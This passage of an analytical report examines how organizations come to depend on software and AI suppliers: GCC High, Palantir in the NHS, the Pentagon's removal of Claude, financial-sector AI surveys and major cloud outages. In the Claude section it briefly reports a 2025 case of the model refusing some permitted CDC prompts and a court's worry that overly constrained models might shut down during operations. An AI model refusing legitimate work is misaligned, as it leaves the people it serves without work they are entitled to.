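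Lorimer, a Microsoft vice president, calls the reporting flawed. He points out that such plans are standard in FedRAMP authorizations and that GCC High undergoes continuous monitoring and annual audits. ProPublica agrees that such conditions were not unusual, but says the circumstances were unusual. Lorimer also describes the review as "comprehensive and exhaustive", which is hard to believe because the team examined two services.

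Microsoft says it has met the conditions, and it may have, but few people can check. The Trump administration cut FedRAMP to roughly two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, while the program issued authorizations at a record pace. GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide for themselves. Many agencies lack the staff for a thorough review, so they depend on the assessment firms, which are paid by the suppliers.

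This oversight may have missed Microsoft's use of foreign engineers. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China, supervised by American "digital escorts", to help maintain government cloud systems, including GCC. The company had used the same arrangement in GCC High. A Justice Department employee said officials there learned of it from the journalists, although department rules barred foreigners from such work without a waiver. Microsoft concedes its written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice.

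This involved the same concern that had made Justice officials hesitate before adopting GCC High, and the department, the assessors and FedRAMP had all reviewed the product since then. The 2024 conditions may not have covered where engineers worked, so the case does not directly test them.

A bigger weakness is that FedRAMP can enforce conditions only if it is willing to withdraw the authorization. It granted the authorization because refusal would have disrupted the agencies already using GCC High, and withdrawal would now disrupt at least as many, so Microsoft has good reason to doubt that FedRAMP would withdraw it. The conditions may still lead to routine repairs, particularly those Microsoft would have made anyway. The cover report could have done more by deterring agencies that were still free to choose, but ProPublica names none that turned to a rival because of it.

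### From a Covid-19 data store to a national platform

Palantir, an American data company that also supplies military software, began working for the NHS in March 2020. It charged £1 to help run a data store that combined information for officials planning the response to Covid-19. The first contract lasted three months, and officials said they would close the store once they had contained the outbreak.

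NHS England, which runs the health service, extended the arrangement beyond three months and in December 2020 gave Palantir a two-year contract worth about £23 million. Foxglove, a campaign group, took legal action over the deals, and the government conceded the case in April 2021. Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, traces Foxglove's long campaign against Palantir back to this challenge. Palantir had received £60 million in Covid-era NHS contracts before it had to bid against anyone, according to the news report *UK lawmakers call on government to ditch Palantir NHS contract*.

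*Urgency* explains the first contract well, since few people in March 2020 would have wanted officials to spend a year comparing suppliers of data software. It explains much less about the contracts of 2021 and 2022, when there was time to hold a competition. The price of £1 also suggests that *supplier revenue* played a part, since a company that charges almost nothing at first presumably expects to earn money later. It was reasonable for the NHS to accept that offer in an emergency, but a low price gives officials little reason to ask how they would stop using the product.

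NHS England eventually held a competition for a permanent system, the Federated Data Platform, which links records that hospitals and other NHS bodies keep separately. A hospital might use it to match patients on a waiting list with free operating theatres. NHS England's *Contract explainer* says that any eligible supplier could bid and that several assessors scored the bids. A consortium led by Palantir won the contract in November 2023, worth up to £330 million over seven years.

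Unlike GCC High, the platform received an approval that was at least partly fresh, because the tender openly set out its wider purpose. The data store meets the three-part test for the years before the tender, when a temporary emergency measure continued without competition. The platform is a weaker case of drift, because somebody examined it for its new use. Palantir's three years inside the NHS probably helped it to win, since it could point to a system that already worked there, but this is an inference. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, lists the fairness of the procurement among critics' concerns.

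### How hard it would be to leave Palantir

NHS England committed to only three years of its contract with Palantir, from March 2024 to March 2027. It could then extend the contract by two years, and then by one year at a time, up to March 2031. It says that other terms also protect it from depending on Palantir. Patient record systems remain separate, users can export their data at any time, and the contract sets out how to move to another supplier. The NHS also owns its canonical data model, a common format for describing things such as dates, beds and patients. Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the underlying software.

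These terms protect the data better than the work that people do with it. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault with tools inside. A hospital that moved to another vault could take its possessions, he said, but would leave behind some of the tools it had used to build them. He agreed that organizations that had very little before were most at risk of being stuck. Greater Manchester has its own mature platform, whose parts it can replace one at a time.

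The platform may be essential in one hospital and barely used in another. According to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament's *NHS* page, 168 hospital and other NHS trusts had signed up, along with 24 groups of the boards that plan local care. Those figures don't show how many trusts could still schedule operations if they lost the platform.

Nobody knows yet how much the platform has achieved. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health research body, told the committee that NHS England had only just commissioned an evaluation that could show what would have happened without the platform. Simpler measures can mislead. Hennessy gave the example of software that shortens a waiting list by removing people who have died or already been treated, though the remaining patients may not be seen any sooner.

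### The 2026 decision

The end of the three-year term forced ministers to decide in public. NHS England had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if it did not want to continue. Two parliamentary committees recommended leaving the contract. Pulse Today's *Government urged to end Palantir contract before single patient record is developed* reports that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called Palantir's presence in the public sector "an unacceptable point of weakness". Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026) reports that the Health and Social Care Committee cited public mistrust, doubts about effectiveness and the existence of alternatives.

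On 16 November 2026 health minister James Frith announced that the contract would continue until March 2029 and then end. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) quotes him calling the extension "a bridge, not the destination". Frith promised that the next contract would emphasize open standards and avoid "over-dependence", but did not say whether Palantir could bid for it. Palantir welcomed the decision. According to Hegarty, its chief lobbyist had emailed MPs that morning about how the company would use the extra time to improve its position for future contracts.

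The extension doesn't prove that the NHS could not have left, because ministers may have agreed with NHS England and Palantir that the platform is improving services. But evidence given to MPs in June suggests that *switching cost* and *no approved alternative* were at least part of the reason for it. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, said that a replacement built entirely by British companies would be "a stretch", and that the NHS would need to think carefully about how much time to allow for other solutions.

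The three-year term had a more visible effect than the conditions on GCC High. It gave MPs and campaigners a date to work towards, and ministers came under enough pressure to announce an end to the contract. But it did not ensure that the NHS would have a replacement by that date. When an MP asked in June whether the NHS could move its data without disruption or excessive cost, the government pointed to the exit schedule in the contract, in an answer published by UK Parliament. *Palantir* (2026), a statement from the Doctors' Association UK (DAUK), supports a call for officials to write an exit plan now, before they choose a new supplier.

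The timetable is a good reason to start early. Although Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) says that the transition begins in January, formal procurement will not start until the second half of 2027, and the government expects it to take 18 months. If procurement starts in July 2027, it will finish in January 2029, leaving about two months to move hospitals to a new system before Palantir's contract ends. If it starts after September, it will finish after the contract has ended. The independent evaluation, led by Imperial College London, is under way, but its final report is also not due until 2029. Unless officials move much faster, ministers will probably have to consider another extension. The existing contract allows two more, of a year each.

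## Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems

British ministers have put off finding out how hard it would be to leave Palantir, but the Pentagon has removed an important supplier. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US military to stop using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, within six months. Claude was already part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that helps officers find and choose targets. The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February.

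The order took Claude away from many users for reasons that had little to do with how well it worked, so what they did next is rough evidence of how much they depended on it. But they had months of warning, and most of the people who described the removal had an interest in how it was seen. Officials wanted it to look easy, while many of the staff and contractors who spoke to reporters wanted to keep Claude.

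### From drone video to targeting

In April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up a team to bring machine learning into military intelligence. The team, known as Project Maven, began with drone video. By December, people had labelled 150,000 images by hand, and the team used them to train software to recognize objects.

Google worked on Maven under a contract worth about $9 million, but did not renew it after employees protested. Palantir took over the work. Maven had therefore continued after losing a prominent supplier once before, when the program was much smaller.

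In 2022 Maven expanded to cover captured enemy material, maritime intelligence and publicly available information. By 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, combined 179 data sources. Its operators could approve or reject targets, rank them and send messages directly to weapons systems. NATO bought its own version in 2025.

| Date | Money and formal status |
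|---|---|
| 2017 | About $70 million in initial funding |
| Fiscal year 2020 | $221 million |
| Fiscal year 2021 | $250 million |
| November 2023 | Program of record at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery |
| May 2025 | Contract ceiling for the Maven Smart System raised from $480 million to $1.3 billion, through 2029 |
| March 2026 | Order to make Maven a program of record under the Pentagon's central AI office by the end of September |

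The sums are not directly comparable because the fiscal-year figures are annual budgets, while a contract ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend over several years. A *program of record* has its own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget, which makes it harder to cancel. The agency counted more than 20,000 active Maven users in the spring of 2025.

Maven is a weak example of drift in purpose because its founders wanted it to spread. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who first directed it, described it in 2017 as a "pilot project" that would bring AI to the rest of the department. Kornweitz objects to the word "creep" on the grounds that developers build such systems to be repurposed, and this objection fits Maven well.

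Maven's growth in authority is harder to judge. Its early leaders described it as support for human decisions. In a 2026 demonstration, the Pentagon's chief AI officer showed a function that recommends which bombers and munitions to assign to each target, and described selecting a target as "Left click, right click, left click." A person still makes the decision, but the software now does much more of the work leading up to it.

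### How Claude came into use

Claude reached the military mainly through other companies' products. By November 2024, Anthropic had partnered with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, which already served government customers. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers.

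The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work. In June 2025 Claude received a high-level authorization through FedRAMP, the program that had struggled with Microsoft's GCC High. The cloud providers and the Pentagon also tested each new version before approving it for operations. In July the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and gave OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements with the same ceiling. The Pentagon therefore had three possible replacements under contract before the dispute began, although Claude was the first model approved for classified networks.

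Anthropic's usage policy limited what the military could do with Claude. The company had relaxed the policy for defense customers, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see the military's prompts. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores either.

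### The argument over Anthropic's limits

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a new AI platform for the whole department. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to include similar wording in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two.

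Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's main objection was to letting a supplier restrict something the military relied on. WFMD quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits would have restricted little of what it planned to do, and the two sides were mostly arguing about who should set them. Thayer (2026) argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s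 Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of a "mission-critical" tool.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave more specific reasons. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, apparently the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

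The fear of a sudden shutdown has little support, because the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model once the military had deployed it. Michael's objection to the phone call is stronger, since no commander wants to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Concern about future versions is also reasonable. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a later ruling in which the appeals judges pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old ones forever.

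One modest example of that risk came in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But any supplier can train a model to refuse requests, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings users cannot inspect. Changing suppliers would therefore not remove this kind of dependence.

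*Supplier revenue* explains only part of Anthropic's behaviour. A company that wants more sales would loosen its limits when a large customer asks, and Anthropic loosened most of them. It then refused to drop the last two, even though Hegseth had threatened to cut it off from the military's other suppliers. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

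### The order to remove Claude

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either label the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat treated Claude as essential to national security. It may have been a bargaining move, but it suggests that senior officials thought Claude would be hard to replace.

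Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, but gave heavier users such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep supplying the military during that time. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

Many civilian agencies moved much faster. The federal personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. The court's account of these removals doesn't mention any essential service stopping. The deal to offer Claude across the government was made only in August 2025, so most of these agencies had probably built little on Claude.

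### Resistance inside the military

Military users had built a good deal with Claude before the order to remove it. In March, Air Force Times carried a Reuters report based on interviews with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors. One contractor said career IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". An official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". People went back to doing some of Claude's tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Excel.

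Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create workflows, which are series of automated tasks. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle. How long the removal took therefore depended partly on what people expected to happen, as well as on how hard the work was.

Removing the model was only part of the job. Maven used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers also stood to lose the AI agents they had made to sift through data. Trade associations told the California court that their members did not know which rules applied to products already built partly with Claude's help.

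Nobody seems to have had a full list of where Claude was being used. The Pentagon decided to remove Anthropic before it ordered contractors to report their reliance on the company. The appeals court later accepted that Hegseth could cut off Anthropic completely instead of starting "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each main contractor, because that would cause delay, expense and uncertainty.

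The record clearly shows *switching cost*, but *trust bred by past success* is harder to separate from *no approved alternative*. Staff called Claude the best model, but in March they had few others to use on classified networks. By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. If he is right, much of the earlier loyalty to Claude came from a lack of choice, though he had good reason to praise the replacements.

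### Seven months to remove one supplier

Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems.

The Pentagon missed its September deadline. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and the rest would be finished by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael did not say what the 90% measured. If it was the share of systems moved, a simple chat window would have counted as much as a targeting workflow that took months to rebuild.

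On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was a little over seven months after the first order and about five weeks after the deadline. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean report based on the BBC's, says the delay occurred because Claude was in several systems.

Accounts conflict on when Claude was removed from Maven. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources said Claude was still in Maven in late September. Both could be partly right if most users had switched while some older workflows still relied on Claude. Michael was speaking on the record about a program he helped to oversee, but he had a reason to make the change sound complete. The BBC's sources were more specific about the date, and the Pentagon's later statement listed Maven among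 the systems it had removed Claude from. Maven's move probably began well before September and may not have ended until the last days of that month.

The whole removal took less time than Saunders estimated, perhaps because Maven did not need replacing. By 2025 Maven reportedly had a "model hub" that offered several language models, including versions of ChatGPT, so Palantir could keep the system and change the model. Officials may also have shortened the reviews. The public record does not show whether they let the new models run before finishing certification, but if they did, the military may now depend on provisional approvals like the one that made GCC High hard to refuse.

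### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The court also noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and were discussing its new Mythos model.

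On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader law from 2018. The majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced its terms.

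On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it. A win for Anthropic would not by itself return Claude to the Pentagon's systems, because even the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers.

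### Whether use outgrew the limits

Claude clearly meets the first part of the three-part test, because Anthropic's policy named two prohibited uses. It also meets the second part, but only because dependence on it grew. In about two years, Claude went from a new product on a partner's platform to part of a wartime targeting system. *The Washington Post* reported that Maven, with Claude, suggested and prioritized targets in Iran, where US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

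No public evidence establishes that the military crossed either limit. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people, including 120 children. He said Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played a part, but that such a use would not have violated its limits. His answer indicates how Anthropic interprets its policy, but it is weak evidence of what the military did because the company could not see how the military used Claude.

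His answer also suggests how much the limit on autonomous warfare still allowed. Software can gain a great deal of authority while a person still approves each target. Reports put Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day with image recognition and 5,000 with language models. As an illustration, if 50 officers each spent ten hours a day approving targets, they would have 30 minutes per target at the lower rate and six at the higher one. The contract would not distinguish between the two cases, although the officers would have to rely much more on the software at the higher rate.

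The third part of the test has a mixed answer. The Pentagon tested each version of Claude, so its reviews of the model kept pace better than Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS did. There is much less evidence that anyone reviewed how heavily the military relied on Claude. Michael conceded in September that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He was presumably referring to classified work, since GenAI.mil had offered Google's Gemini since December 2025. Claude is therefore a good example of software whose users came to depend on it more than their reviews accounted for, though it is unproven that they also used it beyond its limits.

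### Dependence on the supplier and on the function

An organization has *supplier dependence* if it cannot do its work without one company's product, and *function dependence* if it cannot do its work without what the product does, whoever supplies it. Removing Claude tested the Pentagon's supplier dependence but barely tested its function dependence.

The military depended on Anthropic, but only temporarily. Claude may have been critical in February, at least for some classified work, since the Pentagon kept using it in a war after declaring it a security risk. Seven months later, other models were doing that work. Replacing Claude would have been harder if Anthropic had gone bankrupt overnight, because the military would not have had those months to prepare.

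Meanwhile, dependence on the function grew. On 9 March, four days after the memo on removing Claude, Deputy Defense Secretary Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanent program. The same month, the Army announced that it would build Maven into its training. Maven had also expanded when Google, an earlier supplier, left the project.

The change of supplier also removed Anthropic's two contractual limits on the work that Claude used to do. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours before the war began, without the constraints that Anthropic had sought. The law and the Pentagon's own policies still apply to that work.

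Michael's remedy is to use several suppliers, which protects the military against losing any one of them. It would help less if a security flaw or a court order took every language model out of use at once. Commanders who had planned around 5,000 targets a day might then be able to handle only 1,000. To measure that dependence, the Pentagon could remove all language models from one headquarters for a week and record which work its staff could still finish. The return to Excel in March is the closest thing to such a test on the public record, but it covered only some tasks.

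## What surveys and outages reveal about hidden dependence

The Pentagon learned how much it relied on Claude by removing it. Few organizations remove software they rely on, so researchers usually survey people about what they depend on or wait for an outage and see what stops working. Neither method was designed to measure dependence, and the two give quite different results.

### What British financial firms report

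The latest of four surveys of AI in finance by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority is the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Participation was voluntary, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, so firms keen on AI may be overrepresented. The regulators also warn against comparing the years directly, because the respondents and the survey's scope changed.

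Only 105 firms answered the detailed questions about AI agents. Of these, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% let them act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Just 2%, or about two firms, had given an agent broad autonomy. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) also gives a figure of 2% for full autonomy, but as a share of AI uses. The new figure is a share of firms, so a bank with one autonomous agent counts the same as a bank with fifty. The figures also describe the authority that firms say they have granted, so they would not show whether people were approving agents' actions without checking them.

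The number of systems that UK financial firms themselves rated "high materiality", the top category, has risen since 2024, even though their share of all systems fell from 16% to about 7% (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). For both to be true, the total number of systems must have more than doubled. The share fell because firms added many minor systems, so it is not evidence of falling dependence.

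The survey's most worrying result concerns suppliers. Third parties implemented 39% of all systems in 2026 and 53% of the high-materiality ones. In 2024 the shares were 33% and 35%. Scaling each survey to 1,000 systems shows what changed:

| Per 1,000 systems | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party systems | 330 | 390 |
| Of these, high materiality | 56 (17%) | 37 (9%) |
| In-house systems | 670 | 610 |
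| Of these, high materiality | 104 (16%) | 33 (5%) |

In 2024, third-party systems were about as likely as in-house ones to be important, but by 2026 they were nearly twice as likely. The change in respondents may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

Wraight reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI they had built, but only 24% claimed it of third-party AI. For third-party AI, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. Although 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had a firm-wide AI policy, only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. The other half would have trouble noticing that a tool had drifted. Responsibility for AI is also divided. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that most firms in the 2024 survey named three or more people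 or bodies as accountable.

Individual firms differ widely from the averages. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems, while almost half of the respondents had ten systems or fewer. Percentages of systems therefore mostly describe a few heavy users, and in percentages of firms, a small lender counts the same as a large bank.

### Who decides what is critical

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, asked them how they track AI and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. The board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) defines a critical AI service as one whose failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations.

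This is close to what "load-bearing" means, but regulators seldom measure it. A few ask firms to count or rate their critical AI applications, but rely on the firms' own judgement. The FSB found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth whether firms could replace an AI service, and warns that surveys alone may not be enough to assess how critical a service is. Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year.

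Some firms that buy an AI model and modify it report it as third-party, while others report it as developed in-house. A bank could therefore appear to reduce its dependence on suppliers by modifying a supplier's model that it still can't operate without.

US federal agencies must list their AI uses and mark those that are "high-impact". Since 2025, a use has counted as high-impact if the AI is the principal basis for an outcome affecting people's rights or safety.

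| Source | Who answers | Label | What earns the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA | Financial firms that volunteer | High materiality | The firm's own rating of importance |
| FSB | Financial regulators | Critical service | Failure could significantly impair the firm |
| US inventory | Federal agencies | High-impact | AI is the principal basis for a consequential outcome |

The American label is about harm to the public, which is worth tracking but is a poor guide to dependence. An agency might use AI to recommend whether to grant a benefit and still have enough trained staff to decide every case without it. That tool is high-impact but easy to remove. The same agency might use AI to sort incoming mail, which doesn't decide any claims, but an outage could stop every claim from reaching staff.

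### Counting AI in the US government

The yearly totals from the inventories are less reliable than they appear. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses in 2025, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69%. Both use the same total for 2025 but different totals for 2024. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reports that the 2024 inventory ultimately contained 2,133 uses, so 1,757 is probably an early, incomplete count.

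Some of the remaining growth only reflects better reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, after it started to include research projects. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that there had been no major change in actual use (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the increase falls from 69% to about 51%, which is still fast. GAO's earlier audit, *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), found that reported uses of generative AI alone also rose quickly at 11 agencies, from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

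A count of uses is also a weak measure of dependence. Nearly 60% of the uses with a reported status were in a pilot or an earlier stage, and about 9% of the whole inventory had been retired. Some of the heaviest use is missing. The inventory excludes the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, so it would not have shown how far Claude had spread through Maven. The Energy Department reported 340 uses, but the private companies that run most of the American power grid don't report to the inventory.

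Ordinary chatbots are another gap. A White House budget official said in 2026 that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. Some agencies list these commercial products in a separate inventory. A single entry there might cover thousands of people who each decide what to use the chatbot for, so integration creep is likely but hard to detect from the inventory.

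The change of label affected what agencies had to disclose. Under President Biden, agencies flagged AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. The Trump administration narrowed this to AI that is the "principal basis" for one. Brookings matched just over 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32, including software that helps triage threats at FBI field offices, and upgraded eight. Agencies explained more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

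The FBI example shows how such a rule can miss dependence. If software ranks a thousand tips and agents read the top hundred, a person makes every decision to investigate. But nobody decides anything about the other nine hundred, because nobody sees them. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would cover the FBI's software, although it would probably also cover many trivial uses.

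Even where agencies accepted the high-impact label, more than 85% of the uses in operation lacked some of the required information on how the agency was managing the risks.

### A security update that grounded airlines

AI tools run on the same cloud services and office computers as other software, so the best-documented recent outages are relevant to them even though none began with an AI model.

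On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its security software on customers' Windows computers. The software runs deep inside the operating system, where it looks for signs of an attack. The new file required 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing piece, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, had gone down by then.

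The CrowdStrike outage affected a small share of computers but did a lot of damage because the company's customers include airlines, banks and hospitals. Airlines cancelled about 5,000 flights worldwide on the first day. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, who were already scanning the networks of 2,232 American hospitals, saw disruption at 759 of them. They identified 239 failed services that directly concerned patients, such as access to health records.

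Many of the computers crashed whenever they restarted, so they could not download the repair. Somebody had to go to each one and delete the file by hand. After about ten days, 99% of the affected systems were back online.

CrowdStrike let cautious customers stay one or two versions behind on its main program, so that others would find any faults first. This did not protect them from the faulty file, because the setting did not cover the small, frequently released files that specified what the program should look for. An IT department could have approved a version, tested it for weeks and still received untested instructions overnight. Many customers seem to have discovered this only when their computers crashed, and CrowdStrike has since given them control over the smaller files too.

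Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other large American airlines recovered faster from the same CrowdStrike fault. Delta and CrowdStrike still dispute who was responsible for the length of the disruption. Delta restarted many of its computers fairly soon, but its worst bottleneck was the software that matches crews to flights, which could not catch up with the backlog. Asking how much Delta relied on its security software would not have revealed that bottleneck.

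### Failures at a supplier's supplier

The CrowdStrike customers knew they were customers, but an organization can also have an *indirect dependence* on a company it has no contract with, because one of its suppliers relies on that company. The FSB calls such companies nth-party providers and considers them among the hardest parts of the AI supply chain to assess.

Google's cloud service failed on 12 June 2025. Google had added new code to the system that checks whether each request is allowed, and a policy entry with blank fields made this code crash in every region within seconds. Most regions recovered in about two hours, and one large region took nearly three.

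Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and handles logins for other businesses, kept part of a central data store on Google's cloud. When Google's cloud failed, about nine in ten requests to Cloudflare's storage service failed too, and for almost two and a half hours its customers' employees could not start new logins through its login service. A company that bought its login service from Cloudflare and its computing from Amazon might have truthfully told a survey that it did not use Google's cloud.

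ION, a private software company, supplies brokers with programs for processing trades in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Criminals attacked its systems on 31 January 2023, and 42 of its clients lost the service. Some brokers went back to processing trades by hand. The software also helped brokers prepare the data they sent to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator. The commission publishes a weekly table of the positions that different groups of traders hold, which farmers and funds use to judge the market. The table depended on ION, a company most of its readers had probably never heard of. The commission had to suspend the table for three weeks and was still clearing the backlog in March.

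Sometimes an outage reveals a dependence that surprises even the supplier. Amazon's cloud failed on 20 October 2025 after two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database in Virginia. Amazon restored the address in under three hours. But the system that manages its servers relied on that database, and by the time the database returned, the system was too far behind to recover on its own. Amazon said its engineers had no established procedure for this, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The outage affected customers of Lloyds Bank in Britain, among others, and the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the government why Britain's financial system relied on infrastructure abroad.

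An outage can also confirm a dependence that everyone knew about. Starlink, the satellite internet service, went down worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025. Ukraine's drone commander said it was down along the whole front and that his forces had flown combat missions without live video. Ukraine's army learned from the outage what its units could still do without Starlink.

### Why the two methods disagree

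The person who answers a survey works from a list of tools that the organization bought, approved and labelled as AI. That list usually omits the cloud services that a supplier rents, the data file that arrives overnight, and the neighbouring office that plans its week around the tool's output.

This matters most for organizations that think they have a backup. Suppose a bank uses two suppliers to check payments for fraud, and each fails on one day in 100. If the failures are unrelated, the suppliers are down together on about one day in 10,000, or once in 27 years. If half of each supplier's failures instead come from a cloud they both use, they are down together on about one day in 200, 50 times as often. The bank would report two suppliers in a survey in either case. A shared cloud is plausible, since the three largest providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships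 that British firms reported to the regulators.

British respondents seem to sense the problem. According to Wraight, 40% rated their critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years. But a bank can be worried about its suppliers in general without knowing which one to worry about.

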